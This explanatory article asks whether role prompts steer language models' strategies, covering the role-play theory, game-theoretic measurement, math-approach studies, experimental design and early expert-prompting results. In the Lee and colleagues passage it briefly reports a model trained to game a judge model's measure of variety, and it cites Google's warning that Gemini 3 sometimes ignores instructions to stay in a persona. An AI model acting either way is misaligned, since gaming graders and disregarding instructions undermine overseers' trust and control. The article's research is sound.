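# Do role-playing prompts steer language models toward particular strategies? What controlled studies show

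## Role prompts and the argument that they change how a model thinks

A role prompt, also called a persona prompt, tells a language model who to be, such as an expert, a character or a type of person. Examples include "You are an expert mathematician" and "You are a ruthless negotiator". People put role prompts at the start of requests for proofs, contracts and advice, and software developers include them in the standing instructions of their products. Some people only want a certain voice, but many expect a model in the role of a mathematician to approach a problem the way a mathematician does, and so reach a different and perhaps better answer. That expectation rests on a particular view of how language models produce text.

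### How a role reaches the model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast collection of human writing to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In an example from Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies*, a model given "The dog jumped over the" might assign a probability of 0.77 to "fence", 0.12 to "ledge" and 0.03 to "blanket". Software then picks the most likely word, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an answer.

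A language model computes a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far). The tokens so far are the context, and a role prompt is part of it. The words "You are an expert mathematician" shift the probabilities of whatever follows, but they don't switch a setting inside the network to "mathematician". The shift can reinforce itself because the model's own first sentence joins the context too. An answer that opens with "Let G be a finite group" is more likely to have a formal second sentence than one that opens with "Great question!"

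In chat products, the developer usually supplies a system prompt, text placed before the conversation that sets how the model should behave throughout. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the current guide to the company's Claude models, includes a code sample in which the system prompt reads "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" and the user asks how to sort a list of dictionaries. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, with markers showing the source of each.

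A user can also type a role into an ordinary message, where it enters the same context but has less authority than a role set by the developer. OpenAI calls the developer's instructions the developer message and has its models prioritize them over anything the user writes. Models learn this ranking in later training, including instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests and hold a conversation. Where a role is placed therefore matters most when it conflicts with something else in the prompt.

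### Role, instruction, audience and tone

People often use "role prompting" to refer to four kinds of text added to a prompt, only one of which assigns a role. Adding each kind to the same chess question shows how they differ.

| Added text | Prompt | What the addition settles |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | What should White play in this position? | Nothing beyond the task |
| Role | You are a chess master. What should White play in this position? | Who is answering |
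| Explicit instruction | Look for sacrifices. What should White play in this position? | A step in the search for a move |
| Audience | You are talking to a beginner. What should White play in this position? | Who will read the answer |
| Tone | Answer casually. What should White play in this position? | How the answer sounds |

Only the explicit instruction names a method. A chess master may well look for sacrifices, but the model must infer this from the role, and a master might equally decide that a quiet move is better.

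In practice, these categories overlap. Google Cloud lists persona, instructions, constraints and tone separately in a table of prompt components, but notes that a persona can also influence tone. OpenAI recommends opening a developer message with an "Identity" section, separate from the "Instructions", that covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and high-level goals.

Such mixing makes it hard to tell whether the role caused a result. An earlier guide from Anthropic, as it stood in November 2025, illustrated role prompting with a software licence. Without a role, Claude summarised the terms and found that the agreement "seems standard". With the sentence "You are the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company", it found grave risks and advised against signing. But the second prompt also included the fact that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure, and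 it requested a professional opinion. These additions are confounds, meaning that they changed along with the role and could themselves explain the result. The guide's other example, a financial analysis, has the same flaw, because the prompt that casts Claude as a chief financial officer also includes a request to flag concerns and a mention of investors who are wary of how fast the company spends money.

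A cleaner comparison changes as few words as possible. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put 2,410 multiple-choice questions to several models as bare questions, after "You are a…" and after "You are talking to a…", with the same 162 roles filling the blank. A lawyer as speaker and a lawyer as listener then differ by a couple of words. (The roles brought no gain in accuracy over the bare question.)

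### The role-play account of dialogue models

The theoretical idea behind role prompts goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which drew on a 2022 essay signed "Janus". The paper sets out to explain how a model that only continues text can hold a conversation. A developer places a script before the user's words, with a short description of the character the model is to play and a few sample exchanges. The model then continues the script. If it has generalised well from human writing, the most plausible continuation is what a person who fits the description would say next. Shanahan and colleagues therefore say that the dialogue agent "role-plays" the character.

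"Role Play with Large Language Models" argues that comparing a model to an actor is slightly wrong, since an actor studies one part in advance. A model is more like an improviser who has not yet settled on a character. At any moment many characters fit the text so far, and the model's output reflects a distribution over all of them, which narrows as the conversation goes on. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object does not fix on one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits every answer just as well.

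A role prompt can also fit many different characters. "You are a mathematician" could describe a researcher, a schoolteacher or the tortured genius of films, and the training text contains all of them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the role can change during a conversation, because the dialogue extends or overwrites the brief description at the top. A user can therefore lead the agent into a quite different role, intentionally or not.

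Their account concerned the base model, the network before any further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to present-day assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model is already simulating the Assistant when a user writes "You are a chess master", so the new role must either replace that character or become a part the Assistant plays.

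### The argument in four premises

The role-play account explains why a role should change what a model writes. To conclude that it changes how the model works on a problem takes a longer argument:

1. In human text, who is writing goes with how they reason.
2. A model that receives a role infers a writer of that kind.
3. The model then reproduces that writer's method as well as the voice.
4. The task alone would not have called up that method.

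All four conditions must hold before we can attribute a change of method to the role. If only the last failed, the role would be realistic but redundant.

The argument starts from the premise that different kinds of writers reason differently. Its best support is that a writer's method can show in the text. A master's notes on a chess game work through concrete lines of play, while a beginner's notes dwell on threats and captured pieces, and a network that predicts both well must pick up the difference. But plenty of writing hides its method. A published proof, for example, leaves out the failed attempts that led to it. Experts also seldom announce their expertise. A paper in number theory does not begin "I am an expert mathematician", and a sentence like that is more likely to appear in an advertisement or a forum quarrel. The premise would be doubtful if, among texts on the same problem,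 knowing the author's profession helped to predict the vocabulary but not the steps of reasoning.

**From the role to a writer.** *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the boldest case that a language model represents the writer behind a text. People write documents to achieve something, and a model has only the documents. Andreas argues that it can still "infer and represent properties of an agent likely to have produced that context", and that these representations shape the text it generates, much as intentions shape a person's speech. He surveys findings on communicative intentions, beliefs and goals, but grants that the models of the time were error-prone. Shanahan and colleagues claim less, taking no position on whether the network represents a character internally. Measurements of the network's internal state can address that question.

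Andreas's idea is harder to apply to role prompts, because "You are an expert mathematician" describes the writer to come but was written by someone else. Read as plain evidence, it points to a person giving orders at least as much as to a mathematician. Instruction tuning presumably closes that gap, though not necessarily fully. The premise would be weaker if replacing "mathematician" with "carpenter" left the model's output unchanged. It would also be weaker if "You are talking to a mathematician" had exactly the same effect as "You are a mathematician", because the word itself would then explain the effect without an inferred writer.

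Most of the dispute is over whether a role prompt changes a model's method as well as its voice. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) defines a simulated character broadly, including ways of thinking and processing information along with background and writing style. On that definition, a role prompt makes the model favour characters suited to the task. The way models generate text gives this some support. When a model writes out its working, each line becomes context for the next. A model that lists candidate moves and their refutations, as a master would, has those refutations in its context when it chooses a move, so it is hard to separate the effect of the role on its writing from the effect on its method.

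Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, offer a simplified mathematical model that does pull them apart. They split an output into a style and the working that leads to the answer:

P(style, working | role, problem) = P(style | role, problem) × P(working | style, problem)

The role appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the working only through the style. A role can change the method, for better or worse, if different styles lead to different working on the same problem; otherwise, it changes only the voice.

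Training changes this balance. Many recent models were trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program rewards a correct result regardless of how the model reached it. In Oh and colleagues' equations, such training multiplies the weight of each style by a term that grows with that style's chance of reaching the right answer, so styles that produce poor reasoning lose influence even when a role calls for them.

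The measurements partly support this. The researchers had two models solve mathematics problems in the role of a kindergartener, and a third model judged which answers were more childlike. It preferred Llama3.1-8B, which had not been trained on checkable answers, in 50.2% of pairs, and the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had, in about 33%. But the two models differ in far more than that training. In a better-controlled comparison that started from a single model, the score on a test of staying in character fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after the training, and rose to 3.41 when the training prompts included varied roles. The drop is small, but the results suggest that how strongly a role affects a model depends partly on how its developer trained it, and that a finding from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

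A model's abilities also limit what a role prompt can do. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Playing a knowledgeable assistant, it names France, the 2018 winners, as champions because it has no information about the later result. Similarly, "You are a chess master" cannot make a model do calculation beyond its ability, although it might bring out calculation that would otherwise go unused. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a model that talks like a master but plays the same moves it would have played without the prompt.

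A question is evidence about who is likely to answer it. A problem about finite groups suggests a mathematician even if the prompt doesn't name one, so a role may add little. The claim that a role changes how a model thinks is far more plausible when several methods are legitimate and the prompt doesn't specify which to use. Anthropic's earlier guide noted that a data scientist might see different things in a set of data than a marketing strategist would. A prompt like "Analyse this" leaves the method open, so a role could move the Assistant away from its usual approach.

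This is also the easiest premise to test, since the baseline output may already show the method. Google's *Prompt design strategies* notes that the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models generate "thinking" text automatically, so developers generally need not ask them to plan or lay out their reasoning. An explicit instruction might also produce the method at least as well as the role does. Roles could still work in that case, but they would be an indirect way to ask for the method. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) leans towards this view but offers no experiment to support it. It suggests replacing "You are a financial advisor" with a request for an analysis of the portfolio that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth.

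### Who holds the claim today

Researchers still state the full claim, though often as an intuition they intend to examine. Oh and colleagues describe it as the belief that a persona activates "a more relevant and effective subspace of the model's vast parametric knowledge". The companies that build the models have become less clear about their position.

Anthropic has scaled back its claims the most. In its earlier guide, it called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude" and promised better accuracy in legal analysis and financial modelling. In a post of 10 November 2025, it wrote that "heavy-handed role prompting is often unnecessary" with modern models and warned that an overly specific role can make the answers less helpful. The current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, keeps a short section headed "Give Claude a role", where Anthropic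 writes that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone for your use case" and that a single sentence makes a difference. Anthropic no longer promises better accuracy there. "Behavior" could include method, but the guide does not specify this.

OpenAI's advice on role prompts varies by model. For coding with GPT-6 Astra, it tells developers to give the model the role of a software engineering agent with clear responsibilities. A sample prompt for the older GPT-5 begins "You are a world class web developer", then tells the model to write a hidden list of quality criteria and revise its work against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reported that role definitions, "once dismissed as outdated", had returned to the top of the recommended prompt structure for GPT-5.5. The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models, assign no role.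 They describe the behaviour wanted, such as finishing a task before handing it back, and ask the model to consider who will read the result.

Google comes closest to using a role for reasoning itself. It advises developers to put role definitions in the system prompt or at the very beginning of the user's message. Its template for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) opens with "You are a very strong reasoner and planner". Google says that in researchers' evaluations, this template improved results on tests where an agent must follow a complex rulebook. But nine numbered rules for planning and checking follow the opening sentence, so it is unknown how much the role contributes to any gain.

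In its Gemini 3 guide, as of January 2026, Google Cloud warns that the model takes an assigned persona seriously and "will sometimes ignore instructions" to stay in it.

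## What counts as reliably steering a strategy, and how to test it

To show that a role changes a model's method and not just its voice, a researcher needs a definition of method that ignores how an answer sounds. Game theory has one. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

σ(action | situation so far)

In a negotiation, the situation is the history of offers, and the actions are to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. A deterministic rule gives every action a probability of 0 or 1.

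A language model also produces probabilities, but over text, and many texts amount to the same action. "Thank you, I accept" and "Fine, you robber, it's a deal" both close the sale. The probability of an action is therefore a sum:

P(accept | situation) = the sum of P(text | situation) over every text that accepts

A role can shift a lot of probability from polite acceptances to rude ones without changing the total probability of accepting. In that case, "You are a ruthless negotiator" would change the model's tone but not the price at which it sells. The role steers the strategy only if it shifts total probability between actions in the intended direction.

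### The prisoner's dilemma and four probabilities

Researchers who study strategy in language models often use the prisoner's dilemma because it has only two actions. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but two defectors each get fewer points than two cooperators. When the same players meet for many rounds, each can respond to the other's last move in many ways.

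*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy for the repeated game as a map from the history of both players' moves to a probability of cooperating next. The full map is far too large to measure, since nine rounds of play have 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories. A common simplification, which *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* adopts, is to consider only strategies that depend on the last round. The last round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities describe the player. (*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* adds a fifth for the opening move.)

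| Last round | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Player cooperated, opponent defected | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Player defected, opponent cooperated | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move, so its four numbers are (1, 0, 1, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. The coin flipper's moves don't depend on earlier rounds.

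Suppose a coin flipper, a tit-for-tat player and a player using win-stay, lose-shift each face an opponent who cooperates at random half the time. Tit for tat cooperates whenever the opponent has just done so, which is in about half the rounds. The other two also cooperate in about half, and all three average 2.25 points a round. If a role turned a coin flipper into a tit-for-tat player, a study that recorded only the cooperation rate against this opponent would find no effect.

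Real models can look alike in the same way. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between models without roles. In one of them, two small models that are now old, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, cooperated in 95.7% and 95.8% of their moves. The four probabilities tell them apart:

| Last round | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
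| Both cooperated | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Model cooperated, opponent defected | 0.473 | 0.626 |
| Model defected, opponent cooperated | 0.323 | 0.647 |
| Both defected | 0.163 | 0.397 |

Claude 3 Haiku was much more likely to cooperate again after either side defected. The overall rates don't show this difference because most rounds followed mutual cooperation, after which the two models behaved almost identically.

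Conversely, a change in the cooperation rate doesn't always mean the strategy has changed. Tit for tat, for example, always cooperates with a player who always cooperates, and almost never with one who always defects. When two copies of a model play each other, a small change in one copy alters the situations the other faces. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) therefore includes opponents with fixed rules, so that every model faces the same behaviour.

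A fixed opponent also has to create the situations the test is meant to measure. In another of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o mini never defected first, and its few retaliations came just before the match ended. There is therefore no data on how it would have played after defecting, and two of its four probabilities are blank.

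Short games make the estimates rough even when every situation occurs. In a ten-round game, only nine rounds follow another round, which gives about two observations for each of the four probabilities. Measuring a probability near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 observations. Collecting that many for all four takes at least 43 ten-round games, and more if some situations are rare.

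Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, compared ten-round games with four textbook rules and found that most games matched none of them cleanly. They use labels such as tit for tat to describe what the play resembles, not the rule the model follows.

A model's explanation of its move cannot replace the record of its choices. In the tournament with the 75% chance of ending, one of GPT-4o mini's explanations included that figure. A high chance of ending soon is the textbook reason to defect, but the model cooperated, and its explanation gave building trust as the aim.

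### Approach and phrasing in mathematics

A mathematics problem doesn't come with a fixed list of strategies, so researchers must first decide which solutions count as using the same one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups solutions by the decisive step that shapes the argument. One of its problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One approach is to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last, which gives 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260. Another is to split the towers by the colour of the unused cube and add the cases, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

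Under this definition, renaming a method or changing the order of calculation does not make it a new strategy. For example, GPT-5.4 counted every possible colouring of eight cubes and subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour. It labelled this method inclusion-exclusion, but the coders classified it as the approach by cases.

Yang and colleagues collected 80 competition problems and sorted the solutions people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving website into 217 approaches. They then asked four models for a solution to each problem and, in a separate request, for several distinct strategies. Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4, which was also one of the four models tested, matched each solution to an approach, and people settled the disagreements.

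| Model | Correct answers when asked for one solution | Share of the 217 human approaches found when asked for several |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 46% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because it measures a single reply against a community's pooled work. But even with three attempts at a subset of 20 problems, the best model found only 39 of 55 human approaches. The models also found 50 valid approaches that were missing from the human collection.

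None of the models were given a role, but the results matter for testing role prompts. Because accuracy was already between 95% and 100%, adding "You are an expert mathematician" could barely raise the score. It could still change which approach the model takes, and a study that only marks answers would miss that.

Measuring how different two solutions look is no better. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint (for example, coordinates instead of classical geometry). They had people with engineering-related degrees judge 80 pairs of solutions, with two judges per pair. The judges agreed on 80% of the pairs.

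The researchers then checked two standard measures of difference between texts, one based on shared word pairs and the other on numerical representations of meaning, and found both unreliable. Two lightly reworded versions of the same approach scored as more different than two solutions with different approaches. Solutions to the same problem also share a lot of text regardless of approach, such as the restated conditions and the usual first steps, and this obscured the part that differed.

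Solutions can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in approach. Lee and colleagues trained small models with a method that rewards varied text as well as correct answers. In the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem fell from 1.96 before training to 1.52 afterwards. About 81% of the gain in textual variety late in training came from solutions that shared an approach. A role could easily have the same kind of effect, since changing the model's voice changes its wording.

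A language model can do the sorting instead. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and it differed from the people on only two of the 64 pairs where they had agreed with each other. Such a judge is less trustworthy once someone has optimised against it. When Lee and colleagues used a different model's judgement of variety as a training reward, the trained model learned to produce solutions that this judge counted as distinct, but by GPT-5.2's count the number of approaches fell by 38%. So anyone who searches for the role that scores best with one judge should confirm the result with another. Hiding the role from the judge also makes sense, because the judge might otherwise credit a solution that begins "As a geometer" with a geometric method it does not use.

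### What "reliably" demands

A role reliably steers a strategy if its effect has the same direction and a useful size across runs, rewordings, tasks and models. The size needed depends on the purpose. A shift of two percentage points in the rate of accepted offers may matter to a company that handles a million negotiations, but not to someone selling a car.

Repeating the same prompt shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not how much they depend on the prompt's wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked 20 genes from the same experimental data under two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Some models gave highly stable lists when one prompt was repeated, but a very different list for the other prompt. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been a sensible response.

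The effect of a role on one item, such as a question or a game against a given opponent, is the difference that the role makes for a particular model:

d(item, model) = Y(role, item, model) − Y(baseline, item, model)

Y is whatever the study measures, for example the probability of cooperating after the opponent has defected. Averaging d over the items gives an effect D for each model, which has three parts:

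D(model) = δ + u(model) + e(model)

Here δ is the average effect across models, u is how far this model departs from that average, and e is sampling error. Adding games or questions shrinks e but doesn't change u. Only testing more models can show how widely u varies. Its standard deviation, τ, largely determines whether a finding will carry over to the next model. The equation should also have a similar term for rewordings and another for tasks.

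A comparison between prompts has to use the same items for each prompt. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, frame this as a causal question about how the result would change if the prompt changed but the query did not. That question cannot be answered directly from records of ordinary use, because people choose their prompts to suit the task.

A model might solve 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, with or without an expert role. If 80% of the questions asked with the role are hard, compared with 20% of those asked without it, the model will solve 58% with the role and 82% without it. The role will then appear to lower the success rate by 24 points, even though it has no effect.

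The study by Han and colleagues shows how much the spread across models can matter. They had five models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one extra line in the prompt, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Leaving aside the games with the smallest payoffs, the cooperative line changed the cooperation rate, relative to the selfish line, by these amounts:

| Model | Difference in cooperation (percentage points) |
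|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −68 |

The average across the five models is about −11 points, with a standard deviation of about 38, and it does not describe any of them. Researchers would have concluded that the line works as intended if they had tested only Gemini and Claude, and that it backfires if they had tested only Grok and Qwen.

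The effect also changed when Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which should have made no difference because it leaves the game's incentives unchanged. When no payoff exceeded 1, the effect reversed to −22 points in Claude and −46 in Gemini. These one-line personas therefore do not steer cooperation reliably, even if the only requirement is that the effect keep the same sign.

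One limit of the design is that the results pool prompts in five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the model to maximise a reward. The study also had no arm without a persona, so it can show a difference between the two personas but not which one changed the model's behaviour.

### Format changes that should not matter

A role prompt adds words, and it often adds a system prompt where there was none. Such changes can strongly affect a model's behavior even when the content stays the same.

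Much of the evidence dates from before 2025. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts and reported how much the scores varied. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews that study and the work that followed it. In one large comparison of 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored highest. In another, the scores from the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, were 45 points apart.

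More recently, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can still shift accuracy by 30 points.

The most direct evidence on role prompts comes from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They gave models the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise the payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table of labels and values. Two copies of a model with the same version of the persona then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 repetitions of each condition.

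With GPT-5.2, players whose persona was a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those whose persona was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The large gaps may arise partly because the copies respond to each other, so an early defection can set off a long run of them. But layout also mattered against opponents with fixed rules. Against one that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round (on a scale from 0 to 5) with the table than with the paragraph.

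Changing how the prompt displayed the history of the game had a smaller effect, mostly moving cooperation by less than 10 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure sensitivity to prompt details for each claim and each model.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. If a program accepts only "B" and the model writes "The answer is B", a correct answer counts as wrong, and a role that makes the model wordier will seem to make it less accurate. Hua and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) mentions it. A study of roles can avoid the problem by requiring the same answer format in every condition and checking a sample of the replies by hand.

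Trivial variants of a prompt also show how much results change when the role stays the same. If layout changes move the baseline by 15 points in either direction, a 10-point difference between one wording of a role and one wording of the baseline is no evidence that the role had an effect. A fair test therefore uses several versions of each condition and compares the averages.

### A sound comparison

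A comparison between a role and nothing leaves several explanations open. The role might work because of its meaning, because any role would do or because the prompt is longer. Further arms, meaning versions of the test with different added text, can separate these explanations. For a bargaining game they might look like this:

| Arm | Added text | What a comparison with the role reveals |
|---|---|---|
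| Baseline | None | The total effect of adding the role |
| Irrelevant role | You are a patient beekeeper. | Whether any role would do |
| Text of equal length | This game has several rounds. | Whether extra words would do |
| Role | You are a ruthless negotiator. | (The arm under test) |
| Explicit instruction | Do not value cooperation. | Whether naming the behaviour works better |
| Role and instruction | Both sentences | Whether the role adds to the instruction |

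The irrelevant role is a worthwhile precaution because text unrelated to a task can change results a great deal. Batorski and colleagues searched for such text by having a model write system prompts built around personas, rituals or tones of voice. A filter rejected any prompt that contained words related to the task. The researchers kept the prompts that gave the highest accuracy, had the model write variations on them and repeated the process.

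With Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the study, the winning prompts averaged 73% over seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The best of seven standard prompting methods, which use instructions such as "solve the problem step by step", averaged 60%. A program that tailors prompts to each test reached 68% with prompts that were nearly three times as long on average, so length cannot explain the winning prompts' advantage. On a test of graduate-level science questions, prompts made mostly of gibberish did as well as the readable ones. The advantage over standard prompts disappeared with the two smallest models.

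A search selected these prompts for their high scores, so a role picked at random, such as a beekeeper, would probably have much less effect. The prompts also transferred badly. With OLMo-3-7B, a prompt found by searching on medical exam questions scored 14% on school mathematics, while the prompt found for that test scored 90%. But a researcher who tries 50 expert roles and reports the best has also run a search, so the fair comparison is with the best of 50 irrelevant roles.

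Studies often change the role and the instruction together, so their effects can't be separated. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares prompts for the American law school admission test. The minimal version has no system prompt. The structured version casts the model as an instructor with a perfect score and also tells it to identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong answer and confirm its choice. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether prompting matters overall, which was its purpose, but any difference between the two versions can't be attributed to the role alone.

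A two-by-two design solves this by testing all four combinations. The following cooperation rates are invented:

| | No instruction | "Do not value cooperation" |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 60% | 30% |
| "You are a ruthless negotiator" | 45% | 30% |

The role lowers cooperation by 15 points on its own but has no effect when the instruction is present. The interaction is the role's effect with the instruction minus its effect without it, or 0 − (−15) = 15 points. In this example, the role works as an indirect and weaker way of asking for the same behaviour. If the bottom right cell were 15% instead, the role would lower cooperation by 15 points in both columns, so it would be adding something not stated in the instruction.

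The design can mislead when an instruction is very strong. If the instruction alone brings cooperation down to 1%, a role can barely lower it further, so the absence of an added effect is weak evidence that the role is redundant. A milder instruction or a harder decision leaves room for the role to have an effect.

### How many games and how many roles

Models choose partly at random, so small studies of roles produce noisy results. Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of games without a role and in 70% with one, and that each game consists of a single choice. With 25 games per arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

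1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/25 + 0.7 × 0.3/25) ≈ 0.26

or about 26 points either way. The observed difference of 10 points is then compatible with anything from a drop of 16 points to a rise of 36. Such a study cannot show that the role works, and it cannot show that the role is useless either.

A larger study has a better chance of detecting a real difference. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the true rates are 60% and 70%, the study will find a statistically significant difference four times out of five. The standard formula gives the number of games needed in each arm:

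n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Detecting a 5-point difference, between 60% and 65%, takes about 1,470 games per condition. Detecting a 10-point interaction in a two-by-two design takes roughly 700 games in each of the four cells, because the interaction estimate combines the sampling errors of all four.

With only 25 games per arm, the chance of detecting the 10-point difference is about one in nine. Studies that do detect it will also overestimate it, because the observed difference must be about 26 points to be significant. If journals and blogs mostly report the successes, readers will think the effects are more than twice their real size.

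Longer games help less than they seem to, because the choices within a game depend on one another. Twenty-five games of ten rounds contain 250 choices, but if the correlation between any two choices in the same game is 0.5, they carry as much information as 250/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 45, independent ones. Han and colleagues found that Qwen and Grok tended to cooperate throughout a game or defect throughout, so each of these models' games is close to a single observation. Han and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole games, and Ye and colleagues likewise treated each run as one data point. Their 30 runs per condition are ample for detecting a gap of 76 points but could easily miss one of 10.

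Testing many roles also risks false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, a role with no effect has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to have one. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles. If none had any effect, about eight would appear to have one by chance (162 × 0.05 = 8.1), roughly half of them as improvements and half as harm. Someone who published only the best few results could make roles that do nothing look effective.

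One remedy is to lower the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.03% (5% divided by 162), which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Detecting the 10-point difference then takes about 900 games per arm instead of 356. Another remedy, which needs fewer games, is to choose the most promising roles on one set of items and test only those on a fresh set, as Batorski and colleagues did with their prompts.

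The baseline in such a study needs more games than any single role because every role is compared with it. If the baseline scores low by chance, dozens of roles will look good at once. With 162 roles and a fixed total number of games, comparisons are most precise when the baseline gets about √162, or 13, times as many games as each role.

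## Expert roles and correct answers

Most tests of expert roles measure accuracy on questions with known answers. Accuracy measures a model's method only indirectly, but if a role made the model work like an expert, it should get more of the hard questions right. Larger and better-controlled studies have found little or no gain in accuracy, and sometimes a loss, although roles had appeared to help in 2023.

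### The early successes

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of a suitable expert for each request and then answer the request in that role. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with answers written without a role. It judged the expert answer better in 48.5% of cases and the answer without a role better in 23%.

This result reflects how good the answers seemed, not whether they were correct. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and a judge may mistake length for quality. Some of the descriptions also contained part of the answer. One of the three examples given to GPT-3.5 as a guide asks for five effects of deforestation, and the expert in it is described as knowing about the impact on five things, "biodiversity, climate change, soil quality, water resources, and human health".

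*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tried the technique on reasoning tests with right answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues had measured preferences, so the two results are compatible. But the technique had become popular as a way to make models more accurate, and the replication found no significant evidence that it does.

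In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 twelve reasoning tests. Their role prompts led to higher accuracy than the question alone on ten of them. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems with five options each, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%.

Their prompt contained much more than a role. It was a short conversation in which the user assigns the role, the model accepts it and the user then asks the question. The researchers sampled several acceptances, picked the most immersive one and placed it before every question. They also measured what each addition contributed:

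| Text before the AQuA question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| The model is a math teacher | 57.1% |
| The model is an excellent teacher who always teaches correctly, and the user is a student | 60.2% |
| The same, plus a reply in which the model accepts the role | 61.4% |
| The same, plus "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" | 63.8% |

The plain role accounts for about a third of the gain. On AQuA's 254 test questions, the plain role added nine correct answers and the cheerful closing sentence added six. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

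Kong and colleagues also tried roles unrelated to mathematics, using the same conversational format. A farmer and a police officer each scored 59.8% on AQuA, one question behind a mathematician at 60.2%. On SVAMP, which has simpler arithmetic problems, the farmer scored 82.2% and the math teacher 83.8%, while the question alone, with no role, scored 75.3%. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the role having relevant expertise. Unflattering roles did lower the score, and a "math rookie" got 45.3% on AQuA.

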